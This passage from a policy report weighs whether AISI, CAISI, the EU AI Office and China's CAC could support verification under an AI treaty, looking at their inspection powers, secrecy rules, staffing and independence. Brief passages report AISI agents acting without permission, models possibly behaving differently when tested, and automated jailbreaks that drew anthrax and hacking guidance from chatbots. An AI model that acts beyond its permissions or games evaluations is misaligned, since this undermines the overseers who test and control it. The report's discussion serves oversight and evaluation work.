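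| UK Information Commission: warrant | Yes, unless the company disobeyed an assessment notice | 7 days | Yes | Copies, seizure and compulsory explanations | Criminal fine |
| Ofcom: entry | No | 7 days | Only to force entry, and then on suspicion | Copies and compulsory answers | Up to 2 years in prison |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | No | None fixed | For homes, or after a refusal | Copies and compulsory answers | Up to 5 years in prison |
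| European Commission: competition | Yes | None | Where national law requires it | Copies and explanations | 1% of turnover, plus daily penalties |
| European Commission: Digital Services Act | Not expressly | None | Where national law requires it | Copies and explanations of algorithms | 1% of turnover, plus daily penalties |
| UK chemical inspections | No | 48 hours for Schedule 2 | No | As the convention allows | Criminal fine |
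| US routine chemical inspections | No | 48 hours for Schedule 2 | Only if the company refuses | As the convention allows | Civil penalty, or up to a year in prison |

### Routine inspections without suspicion

Treaty inspections are routine, so a law that allows entry only on suspicion of a breach would not work. Several of the regulators' powers allow entry without suspicion, but only if the company does not refuse. If a company refuses entry to Ofcom's inspectors, Ofcom must convince a magistrate that there are reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it can enter by force. Ofcom could still have the company prosecuted for obstruction, but a conviction a year later would come too late for inspectors to find out what was on the servers that day.

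The Information Commission's rule suits a treaty better because disobeying an assessment notice is enough on its own to justify a warrant. Parliament would still need to remove the right to delay the visit by appealing.

In the United States, an administrative warrant would probably work for declared data centres. The inspectorate could choose sites from the chip register, partly at random and partly by size, and the government could explain the method to a judge. American courts allow inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms and mining, but the Supreme Court has kept that list short and is unlikely to add AI soon.

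An undeclared data centre would be harder to inspect. Another government might suspect that one exists because of satellite images or unusual electricity use. Under the rule for chemical challenge inspections, an American judge would have to find probable cause before inspectors could enter without the owner's consent. To establish probable cause, the accusing government might have to reveal intelligence it would rather keep secret.

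Each regulator's powers are also limited to enforcing its own laws, so the Information Commission could examine a model's training data but would have no good reason to count the chips.

Section 119 of the UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* is closer to what a treaty needs. It lets the regulator inspect personal data when an international obligation of the UK requires it, and operate and test the equipment that processes the data. The regulator normally has to give written notice first. Parliament could write a similar section for AI, but it would have to cover computing hardware and models as well as personal data, and include an express right to enter the building.

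### Foreign inspectors

The Information Commission can send only its own members and staff into a building under an assessment notice. Ofcom has more freedom over whom it sends, because it can authorise people in writing, and officers with a warrant can bring others, who may use the same powers under supervision. Ofcom could perhaps bring a foreign AI expert this way, but the visit would still have to serve Ofcom's own investigation.

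Under the GDPR, the host authority in a joint operation can give investigative powers to officials from another EU country, if its national law allows. These officials must work under the host authority's guidance and with its staff present. Chemical inspectors are also escorted, but they decide what to inspect.

An AI treaty would need the approach used for chemical weapons inspections, because an inspectorate that could examine only what the host government chose would be a weak check on that government. The implementing law should give the international team its own rights of entry. The national authority could accompany the team, call the police, and intervene if the team exceeded its mandate.

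### Data in another country

A developer's London office may contain little more than desks and laptops, while its model weights and training logs are stored in Texas. Ofcom's powers of entry cover only premises in the UK, but its officers can use a warrant to demand electronic information accessible from those premises. The Information Commission's warrants similarly cover evidence that can be viewed on equipment in the building. If an engineer in London can open the training logs, British officers could probably require a copy.

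Courts have supported the European Commission on this point. In April 2024 its officials inspected the Dutch and Polish offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, under the EU's law on foreign subsidies. They asked for employees' mailboxes on servers in China. Nuctech argued that handing them over could break Chinese law. The president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the Commission's demand, and Nuctech lost its appeal against that refusal in March 2025.

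A company can block remote access by arranging its systems so that nobody in London can open the logs. Inspectors also cannot reliably check hardware remotely. A spreadsheet opened in London might list 20,000 chips at a Texas site that holds 50,000, and someone would have to go there to find out. The British authority has no right to enter the building, so the inspection would have to take place under American law, with an American warrant if the owner objected.

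## Could these bodies pass company secrets to an international inspectorate?

Under current law, these bodies mostly cannot pass company secrets to an international inspectorate unless the company agrees. A national authority collects confidential business information to send some of it abroad, but most secrecy laws exist to stop officials from doing that. None of the rules that bind the AI Office, CAISI, AISI and CAC mentions an international inspectorate.

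The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent. British and American law lets officials send chemical companies' secrets to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the convention's inspectorate in The Hague, and the convention restricts how the organisation handles them.

### The Confidentiality Annex

The restrictions are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which allows the organisation to ask only for the minimum information it needs. The state that supplies a document decides whether it is confidential, and the OPCW's director-general can also treat it as confidential if a leak could do damage. Confidential documents have three levels: restricted, protected and highly protected. Everyone who holds a document must give it more protection at each higher level, according to the OPCW's *Section M* (2008), part of its handbook on declarations.

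If Britain sends the OPCW a plan of a chemical plant and marks it highly protected, OPCW employees may see it only if they need it for their work. Each employee's job description specifies how much confidential information they may see. The OPCW must give Britain at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see information about British sites. If inspectors need the plan only when they visit, it can stay locked up at the plant instead.

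OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. Inspectors must not record information they happen to see that is unrelated to the convention. If a state alleges a leak, the director-general must investigate promptly, and in serious cases can waive the employee's immunity so that a court can try the case.

The annex gives companies much less help after a leak. The OPCW is not liable for what its staff disclose. The member states appoint a Confidentiality Commission to consider disputes between a state and the organisation, under OPCW rules that provide for a written claim, a defence and mediation. The commission wanted the Permanent Court of Arbitration to act as its registry, because using the OPCW's own lawyers could look like a conflict of interest. A company cannot bring a case itself. It has to persuade its government to bring one, and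 no government appears ever to have tried.

The US Congress partly filled this gap in its 1998 implementing act, which lets companies sue the US government in American courts for harm that OPCW inspectors cause. AI developers would probably insist on a similar right, because a leak could cost them far more than it would a chemical company.

Under the annex, the OPCW also routinely gives each member state the other members' declarations, so that it can judge for itself whether everyone is complying. Under an AI treaty on the same pattern, the American and Chinese governments would read what each other's developers had declared.

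### The secrecy duties of the four bodies

| | Whom the duty binds | Penalty for an official who leaks | Disclosure to an international inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the AI Act | Discipline, up to dismissal | Not mentioned; sharing with foreign regulators is possible |
| CAISI | Federal officers and employees | A fine, up to a year in prison and loss of the job | Forbidden unless another law authorises it |
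| AISI | Civil servants and contractors | Up to two years in prison if the Official Secrets Act applies | Not mentioned; probably depends on the company's consent |
| CAC | Officials and institutions involved in assessments and inspections | Discipline, or prison if the leak is a crime | Not mentioned; illegal disclosure abroad is a crime |

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act protects trade secrets, including source code. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators in countries outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate secrecy. An international inspectorate is not a country's regulator, so Article 78 does not clearly cover it. The treaty could supply the missing permission, but only if the EU itself concluded it, rather than just member states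 such as France and Ireland. Treaties that the EU concludes bind the Commission and take precedence over EU regulations.

Unlike the OPCW, the EU can also be liable for its officials' carelessness. In 1973 Stanley Adams secretly gave the Commission documents about pricing practices at his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission later handed over copies that helped the company identify him, and Swiss police arrested him. In 1985 the EU's Court of Justice ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses.

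**The United States.** The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets in a way "not authorized by law". In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's own regulation counts as authorisation only if Congress gave the agency power to make it. The Commerce Department therefore could not, on its own authority, write a rule allowing CAISI to send secrets abroad. Under *Medellín*, a treaty may not be enough either, so Congress would have to authorise the disclosure.

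CAISI's voluntary agreements with developers could add another obstacle. Little is public about their terms, but they may be cooperative research and development agreements, a common type of contract between federal laboratories and companies. If so, a separate statute forbids CAISI from disclosing the company's trade secrets and lets the government keep the results of the joint work secret for up to five years. The inspectorate might then be unable to get CAISI's test results, the information it would most want from CAISI.

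The UK's AISI has not published its agreements with developers either. They almost certainly require confidentiality, and a company could sue if AISI passed on its secrets without permission. Developers have sometimes consented to sharing. In late 2024, for example, AISI and its American counterpart published joint reports on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But both companies had good relations with both governments, and neither had to worry about a rival's government seeing the details.

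The Official Secrets Act 1989 protects state interests such as defence, security and international relations, so it does not automatically cover a developer's training method. It does cover confidential information from an international organisation if disclosing it would be damaging. A British official who leaked an inspectorate's file on a Chinese developer could therefore be prosecuted, while one who leaked the same kind of facts about a British developer might face only dismissal and a lawsuit.

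**China.** The Interim Measures forbid officials to leak trade secrets or illegally provide them to others, but set no penalty of their own. Under the criminal law, anyone who illegally provides trade secrets to a foreign organisation can go to prison for up to five years, or longer in serious cases. An official who sent a developer's file to the inspectorate would want a Chinese law that clearly made this legal. The Cybersecurity Law also lets officials use what they learn under it only for cybersecurity. The government could remove both obstacles when it ratified the treaty, but it could also classify technical data as state secrets and use that to justify an incomplete declaration.

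Freedom of information laws deal with a different danger, that a journalist or competitor will ask the authority for its files. The American law exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The British one exempts trade secrets and information given in confidence, though officials must weigh the public interest before withholding trade secrets. These exemptions let an authority refuse requests from the public, but they don't authorize it to share the information with an inspectorate.

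The laws implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention let officials pass company secrets to its inspectorate, the OPCW. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act lets officials disclose a company's information with its consent, for the purposes of the convention, or in a few other cases, and makes any other disclosure a crime. The American implementing act exempts companies' confidential information from freedom of information requests, requires officials to give the OPCW the information due under the convention, and punishes unlawful disclosure with up to five years in prison. An AI law could copy these provisions almost word for word.

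### Britain's list of 35 countries

Britain, by contrast, may soon tighten its rules on sharing information abroad. In October 2026 the government proposed using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the Five Eyes, Telecompaper reported. The EEA consists of the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Five Eyes is an intelligence partnership of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The proposal would therefore limit sharing to partners in 35 countries besides the UK.

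The bill began with a looser rule. The opposition's Ben Spencer said it let cybersecurity regulators share information with "relevant overseas authorities" for specified purposes, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18* (2026), the transcript of a February Commons committee debate. Narayan told the committee that regulators would have to consider whether each disclosure was relevant and proportionate. MPs later voted 246 to 162 against an amendment to stop some sharing of information for criminal prosecutions with countries that could not guarantee a fair trial, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

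Even the 35 countries might not see company secrets. When a cyber incident at a digital service provider affects another country, the UK's incident response team may warn that country's authorities, but the warning must leave out confidential information and anything that could harm the provider's security or commercial interests, according to the House of Commons' *Explanatory Notes* (2025) on the original bill. The UK science department's factsheet, DSIT's *Information sharing* (2025), adds that anyone who receives information under the bill must get consent from any business it identifies before passing it on for a purpose outside the cybersecurity regulations. An AI treaty would be such a purpose, so a developer could block the disclosure by refusing consent.

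Suppose Britain wants to send a full report on an AI incident at a data centre to an AI inspectorate in Geneva that employs Chinese and Indian staff. British officials obtained the report using the investigation powers that Smith expects the bill to create.

If the final law allows sharing only with the authorities of listed countries, Britain could not send the report to the inspectorate, because it would not be the authority of any country. Basing it in Geneva or staffing it entirely with Canadians would not make it a Swiss or Canadian authority.

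If the law did allow sharing with an organisation based in a listed country, the next concern would be whether its staff might pass secrets to their own governments. Under rules like the Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex, a Chinese inspector works for the organisation and may not pass confidential information to the Chinese government. Giving that inspector a file is therefore legally different from giving it to China, but British ministers would have little way of checking that the inspector kept it secret. The National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 years in prison for disclosing trade secrets on behalf of a foreign power, though a court could try an inspector only if the organisation waived the inspector's immunity. If the organisation circulated declarations to every member, as the OPCW does, the Chinese and Indian governments would also receive Britain's declaration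 directly.

Britain could ask that only staff from the 35 countries handle its files. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state refuse individual inspectors, but if refusals leave too few inspectors, the OPCW's director-general can take the matter to its executive council. If Britain refused every Chinese inspector, China would probably refuse British and American ones, and each side would be inspected only by its friends. China could cite 1999 reports in American newspapers that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

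The list would also exclude Japan, Korea, Singapore and Kenya, which already work with Britain in the international network of AI institutes.

The House of Lords is due to consider the Commons' amendments to the bill on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. Even if the limit survives, an AI treaty could still work, because Parliament could give the national authority a separate power to send declarations to the inspectorate. The limit would then apply only to information that officials obtained under the cyber law. But MPs who had just voted to keep cyber reports within 35 countries might be reluctant to share AI declarations with many more.

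### Why developers fear leaks

Leaked weights would probably be a developer's worst loss. A competitor who stole a chemical plant's records would still have to build the plant, but anyone with enough hardware can run a stolen model. At one byte each, the 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's V3 take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The developer cannot get leaked copies back, and whoever has them can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

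A leak of security methods could help a thief steal model weights. An international inspectorate would be an obvious target if it held a file describing every leading developer's defences. A few pages on which training methods worked would also be easy to leak, and could save a competitor months of experiments.

An authority can pass on results, hashes or summaries and leave the raw data where it is, which is the best reply to these worries. A hash is a cryptographic fingerprint that can be made from training records or model weights. A common type is 64 characters long, however large the file.

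For example, a developer finishes a training run in March and calculates a hash of the run's logs. The national authority sends the hash to the inspectorate with the run's dates and total computation. In September an inspector visits the developer, calculates the hash again from the logs on site and compares the two hashes. If they match, nobody has changed the logs since March, and the inspectorate has confirmed this without needing a copy of them.

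A hash can give away the data behind it if the data has few possible values. If a company hashed only the number of chips at a site, and everyone knew the number was below 100,000, anyone could find it by hashing every possible number, which would take a computer less than a second. To prevent this, the company would have to add a long random number to the data before hashing it, and reveal that number only to the inspector. A matching hash also does not prove that the logs were accurate in the first place, so inspectors would still have to compare them with the chips and the electricity bills.

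Summaries have a similar weakness. If the national authority reports that a model failed a test of its hacking abilities, other governments have to trust whoever ran the test and wrote the summary. The inspectorate should therefore be able to check a random selection of results against the full records at the developer's offices. The United States already accepts chemical inspections on roughly these terms. Inspectors can take samples at American plants but may not take them out of the country for analysis.

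### What a declaration needs

Very little of a developer's most valuable information has to leave the building.

| | In the declaration | Stays with the company or the national authority |
|---|---|---|
| Computing sites | Address, owner, and the number and type of chips | Building plans, network layout and customers' data |
| Training runs | Developer, site, dates and amount of computation | Code, training data and the design of the model |
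| Models | Hash of the weights | The weights |
| Tests | Abilities tested, method and score | Questions, answers and ways around the safeguards |
| Security | Which standard the company meets and who checked | Details of the defences |
| Serious incidents | Date, what happened and what the company did | Full logs and weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet |

Some of the items in the middle column are secrets too. Developers often keep secret how much computation they use, because it reveals to competitors how much they are spending and how efficiently they train. The chemical convention has a partial solution. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in large quantities, a plant declares its production as a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

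An AI declaration could give a range instead of an exact figure, reporting a run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations as "between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶". Other governments could then see which runs were near a limit, but the range would be too vague for the inspectorate to check against the data centre's declaration. The treaty could give the inspectorate the exact figure and other governments only the range.

Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty also requires developers to hand over their training code, because its agency has to decide whether each training run may go ahead. An inspectorate that only enforced a limit on computation would not need a copy, and could read the code at the developer's offices if the computation figures looked wrong.

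## Do these bodies have the staff and money for verification work?

AISI probably has enough technical staff to check Britain's one frontier developer, Google DeepMind. CAISI would have to check about five developers, with roughly an eighth of AISI's money and less than a third of its staff. The AI Office is better staffed than CAISI, but it already supervises more than 30 model providers.

### What each body has

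The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has £66 million a year in funding, about $88 million, and more than 100 technical staff. The science department's annual report, DSIT (2026), gives the same staff figure. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole workforce at roughly 100, which is probably too low because AISI also has policy and operations teams. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that organisations like AISI have one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, which would give AISI at least 110 people.

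Published comparisons of AISI's budget with CAISI's seem to conflict because only one of them includes a loan to CAISI. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, put AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's. In July, Transformer had put it at almost six times. Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the year, and AISI's $88 million is 8.8 times that. Transformer also counted half of a $10 million loan that covered two years and came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government. That brings CAISI's total to $15 million, and AISI has 5.9 times as much.

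The loan covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and fiscal year 2026 ended in September, so $10 million is now the better figure.

Transformer also reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff, which suggests that CAISI has fewer than 40 people. Its budget is consistent with that. IFP estimates that a technical post at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $15 million would pay for 43 people and nothing else. A few departures matter in an office this small. CAISI has no permanent director, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported in October that the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials.

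CAISI's budget could grow. Before Anthropic released Mythos, the White House requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027. The AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise $20 million, the most that a House spending rule allowed. IFP thinks CAISI needs $26 million for a minimal version of its current duties and $84 million to do all of them properly. Those duties include advising other agencies and shaping international standards, but not inspections.

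The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, according to a Commission reply to the European Parliament reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. More than 40 worked in its AI safety unit, and most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page gives a total of more than 125 staff and lists six units, including ones for robotics, health and innovation. Much of the office therefore has little to do with supervising models.

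Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office has 140 staff in total, but not all of them supervise these models. Its safety unit would have to grow to about four times its size to reach 160, though some staff in the regulation unit also work on models. The office was recruiting in 2026, and the news site Forkast interpreted a hiring surge in September as preparation for enforcement. But the Digital Omnibus has also given the office many AI systems to supervise, and some of the new staff will have to work on those.

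The five institutes in Asia and Canada are smaller, and the available figures come from older government announcements. Korea planned for about 30 staff when its institute opened. Japan's institute had about 30 staff in 2025, and the government wanted to double that. Canada announced C$50 million over five years. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre started with S$50 million in 2022, two years before it became the country's AI safety institute. The IndiaAI Mission set aside 204.6 million rupees, about $2.5 million, for all its work on safe and trusted AI.

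| Body | Budget | Total staff | Technical staff | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million a year | Probably 110 or more | More than 100 | 2026: AI Security Institute, DSIT |
| CAISI | $10 million a year, or $15 million with the loan | Probably under 40 | Not known | July and November 2026: Transformer, ABC News |
| AI Office | €46.5 million, possibly for more than one year | More than 140 | Not known | Budget 2025: Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*; staff mid-2026: Pisonero Hernández |
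| AI Office's safety unit | Not known | More than 40 | More than half | Mid-2026: Pisonero Hernández |
| CAC (AI work) | Not known | Not known | Not known | None |
| Korea | Not known | About 30 planned | Not known | 2024: government |
| Japan | Not known | About 30 | Not known | 2025: government |
| Singapore | S$50 million in total | Not known | Not known | 2022: government |
| Canada | C$10 million a year on average | Not known | Not known | 2024: government |
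| India | 204.6 million rupees in total | Not known | Not known | 2024: government |

A headcount for CAC's central office would not mean much anyway, because its provincial offices do the first round of testing.

### The chemical and nuclear inspectorates

The OPCW has about 100 staff enforcing the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, which draws on a database of 33 arms control treaties. These staff carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, a little over two per facility.

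A treaty that required inspectors to stay on site would need far more people. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. The same arrangement at 20 data centres would take 600 inspectors, and the host country would have to look after them.

International inspectorates have usually avoided this by using cameras, seals and sensors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that these inspectorates use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors that states send to each other. For AI, the researchers propose continuous monitoring of chip exports and electricity, with routine visits to the most important sites and extra visits when something looks wrong. That would keep the number of visits down, but someone would have to build the monitoring network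 first.

### An estimate for a country with five developers

A national authority's yearly workload, in days of one person's work, is roughly:

**(models × days per evaluation) + (site visits × days per visit × team size) + (declarations × days per declaration)**

Suppose a country has five frontier developers and 20 large computing sites. In a low case, each developer produces two new models a year, and five people spend four working weeks testing each model. A team of four visits each site once a year, which takes five days including preparation and the report. Developers and site owners submit declarations every quarter, and each declaration takes two days to check.

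In a high case, the authority evaluates eight models a year from each developer, because the treaty also covers major updates and models that a company keeps for itself. Each evaluation takes 500 days of work. A team of six visits each of the 60 sites twice a year, close to the nuclear agency's rate, and stays for eight days. Each declaration takes five days because officials compare it with electricity bills and customs records.

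AISI's record gives some support for the 500-day figure. According to DSIT, AISI had tested more than 30 models by March 2026, or about a dozen a year. A hundred technical staff working 200 days each would provide 20,000 days of work a year. If they spent 30% of that time testing a dozen models, each model took about 500 days. The 30% is a guess, and AISI had fewer staff in its early years, so the true figure could easily be half that.

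| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations | 10 × 100 = 1,000 days | 40 × 500 = 20,000 days |
| Site visits | 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 days | 120 × 8 × 6 = 5,760 days |
| Declarations | 100 × 2 = 200 days | 260 × 5 = 1,300 days |
| Total | 1,600 days | 27,060 days |
| Full-time staff, at 200 days a year | 8 | 135 |

Adding support staff at IFP's ratios raises the totals to 9 people in the low case and 158 in the high case. IFP's cost model also adds 10% for overheads, then 10% for contracts and 8% for computing, so the authority would cost about $4 million a year in the low case and $72 million in the high case. CAISI could afford the low case now, but the high case is about seven times its regular budget.

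Staffing needs depend most on how long each evaluation takes. If that time fell from 500 days to 100 in the high case, the authority would need 55 technical staff instead of 135. Visiting each site once a year instead of twice would reduce the staff needed by only 14 people.

A low threshold for registering chips would also add work. The 16-chip threshold in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty could bring in thousands of small sites. If 2,000 of them submitted declarations every quarter and each declaration took half a day to check, the authority would need another 20 people. Software could do most of the checking, but staff would still have to chase late declarations and call owners whose figures made no sense.

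### Why the real number is probably higher

The formula gives 24 full-time staff for the OPCW's 241 industry inspections on the low assumptions about visits and 58 on the high ones. The OPCW has about 100. Some of the difference is due to other work, such as inspecting military sites, but a real inspectorate clearly needs more people than the formula estimates from visits alone.

The formula also spreads the work evenly over the year, but developers do not release models evenly. If an authority had 30 days to finish an evaluation that takes 500 person-days, it would need about 24 full-time staff. If three companies submitted models in the same month, it would need 71. AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, which is possible only when staff can drop other work.

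The formula also leaves out the work of designing tests. IFP budgets $24.6 million a year for developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. At $350,000 a post, the first sum would pay for about 70 people and the second for about 39.

Countries could share the cost of designing tests. The AI Security Institute (AISI) already publishes Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and released more of the code behind its tests in June 2026. A small institute could start with these tools and concentrate on running tests, though it would still need staff who could tell when a test had stopped working.

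On these assumptions, AISI could comfortably handle Britain's share, because evaluating eight models a year from one developer would take 20 people even at 500 person-days per model. CAISI could manage the low case for all five American developers, but in the high case it would need more than three times its probable staff. The United States has the most to check but one of the smaller testing bodies, and only Congress can change that for more than a year or two at a time.

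### Hiring against the companies

Most jobs AISI advertises pay between £65,000 and £145,000, according to Jobs Radar, which reposts the adverts. The top of that range is about $195,000, almost the same as the $195,200 that IFP uses for a CAISI scientist. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that inspectors at the OPCW and the nuclear agency earn $80,000 to $130,000, while a senior engineer working on frontier models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A company can therefore offer an experienced tester between two and a half and fifteen times the top of AISI's usual range.

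AISI has still hired good people. The New York Times reported that many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies, and some describe the job as a "tour of duty." Xander Davies, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, took the job instead of one in San Francisco. The work is interesting, and AISI sees important models before almost anyone else.

It is less clear that a treaty authority could recruit on the same basis. Much of its work would be checking declarations and accompanying foreign inspectors around data centres, which is unlikely to attract researchers away from companies. But former auditors or data-centre engineers could do that work well and would cost less. The scarce researchers could then work on the models.

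Public bodies also compete with each other for staff. Transformer found that at least two people left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, told Transformer that AISI could work like a start-up within government because it was free from much of the usual bureaucracy. An authority that must follow ordinary civil service hiring rules may lose candidates to AISI as well as to Anthropic.

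Security clearance adds further delay. The usual level for secret work in Britain generally requires at least two years of recent residence, and the highest level requires ten, according to the AI Security Institute's careers page. A researcher who arrives from California might have to wait years before handling the most sensitive files. A treaty authority would hold several companies' secrets at once, so more of its jobs would probably need clearance.

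Staff would also leave. The OPCW limits its staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame that rule for a loss of expertise. AI changes so fast that some turnover among testers might be useful. Staff who know how a particular company keeps its records would be harder to replace, because that knowledge takes years to build and matters only to the authority and the company.

### Depending on the companies

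AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing infrastructure, which lets it run models with downloadable weights and develop its own tests. But it normally tests closed models, such as Claude or Gemini, on computers that the developer controls. The developer can see much of what the testers are doing, and could slow them by limiting how many questions they send.

IFP's allowance for computing, 8% of staff and overhead costs, would come to about $5 million a year in the high case. That could be enough if developers had to provide free access to their models, but it would be too little if the authority had to pay for thousands of long tests by AI agents or wanted its own secure machines for running copies of the weights. A treaty could require developers to pay for the computing and forbid them to watch the tests. The EU has already adopted a ban on watching, but a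 body that can test models only when developers invite it would have to negotiate both terms.

The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers do not get information about how the leading models are trained. Money for computing would not make up for that. Without this information, researchers who are very good at finding out what a model can do might still have no way to check whether its developer declared the right amount of computation.

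### How much automation can save

AI evaluation is already highly automated. AISI's team used an algorithm that sent a chatbot thousands of questions and prompts to get it to give instructions for making anthrax. The team got hacking advice from a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. A test that runs overnight takes very little staff time, and running it on a second model costs almost nothing extra.

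People still have to work out what the results mean. IFP points out that evaluators read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty. They also have to try different tools and instructions to find out the most a model can do. AI graders can do some of the reading, but people have to check them. AISI is also studying whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. If they do, an automated test could be falsely reassuring.

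Tests also become outdated as models improve. IFP's expectation that they could last many years before needing major updates looks optimistic, at least for hacking. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, models would be completing tasks about 28 times as long after two years, and every model would pass a test that was hard at the start.

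Tests need more supervision when they let agents do more. AISI stopped the relevant work to investigate after its agents acted without permission in July. Narayan reported that it is now adding real-time monitoring and restricting the agents' internet access. Software can do part of the monitoring, but someone has to be available to stop the test. The government has committed £115 million, more than AISI's annual budget, to two programmes, one on AI biosecurity and the other to build a team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents.

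Even if automation eliminated the evaluation work, the high case would still need 35 people for site visits and declarations. If it cut evaluation from 500 days per model to 100, which is more realistic, site visits would make up just over half of the work. AISI and CAISI have had little reason to hire for those visits, so an authority that planned to rely on automated testing should fill its first new posts with people who can inspect data centres in person and count the equipment.

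## How independent are these bodies of ministers and companies?

None of the four main bodies is independent of its government. AISI and CAISI are offices inside government departments, the AI Office is part of the European Commission, and CAC answers to the Communist Party. AISI and CAISI also depend on companies for access to the models they test, and the companies can refuse it.

Independence may not matter for every duty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to designate a national authority but does not require the authority to be independent, and Britain's is part of a ministry. A declaration is a statement by a government, so someone in government has to approve it.

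Independence matters most for findings that the inspectorate can't check itself. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, whatever the host country's ministers want. Repeating months of tests on a model's hacking abilities is much harder, so other governments would have to trust the national authority's results. Independence also matters because the authority might have to report that its country's most valuable company had broken the treaty.

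National anti-doping agencies have a similar problem because they test their own countries' champions. In 2016 an investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency found that Russia's sports ministry had directed a scheme to hide athletes' positive tests. Since 2021 the World Anti-Doping Code has required national agencies to make operational decisions independently of sport and government.

### Two legal models

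EU data protection law has one of the strictest rules on independence. Under Article 52 of the GDPR, members of a data protection authority may "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody". The authority chooses its own staff and has a separate, public budget. Its members serve for at least four years, and a government can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job.

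The Court of Justice of the EU had already taken a strict view in 2010, under an earlier law, in a case against Germany (C-518/07). Germany's states supervised the authorities that checked how private companies used personal data. Germany argued that these authorities only had to be independent of the companies, and that in a democracy ministers should oversee officials.

The court disagreed. It pointed out that a state government might favour companies that were important to the local economy, or might want to use their data itself. The Commission did not have to prove that any minister had interfered, because the risk of interference alone could lead officials to adjust their decisions in advance to suit the ministry. Parliaments could still appoint the authorities' leaders and require them to report.

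In 2012 the court also ruled against Austria, partly because Federal Chancellery officials staffed the office of the country's data protection authority. An AI authority staffed by Cabinet Office officials would have the same problem.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, requires less independence. Article 8 requires an effective separation between the nuclear regulator's work and that of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. A minister can still oversee the regulator as long as the state maintains this separation.

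Japan belonged to the convention, but its nuclear regulator was part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, a parliamentary investigation found that the industry had captured its regulators. Japan replaced the regulator with an independent commission in 2012. The convention relies on members to review each other's reports, but those reviews had not led Japan to make this change before the accident.

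CAISI would struggle to meet even the nuclear standard. Its page on the NIST website describes it as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Its tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If CAISI became the treaty authority, a company that disliked the treaty could ask it to lobby against the treaty.

### CAISI in 2026

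In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but he was gone after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department chose Chris Fall in his place while Burns was still in the process of joining. The Washington Post reported instead that the White House had Burns removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, an account repeated in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

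Fall said in May that "independent, rigorous measurement science" was essential to understanding frontier AI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, and the department expected to announce a successor within weeks (*Scoop*, 2026). In November ABC News reported that there was still no permanent director, and the head of NIST was doing both jobs.

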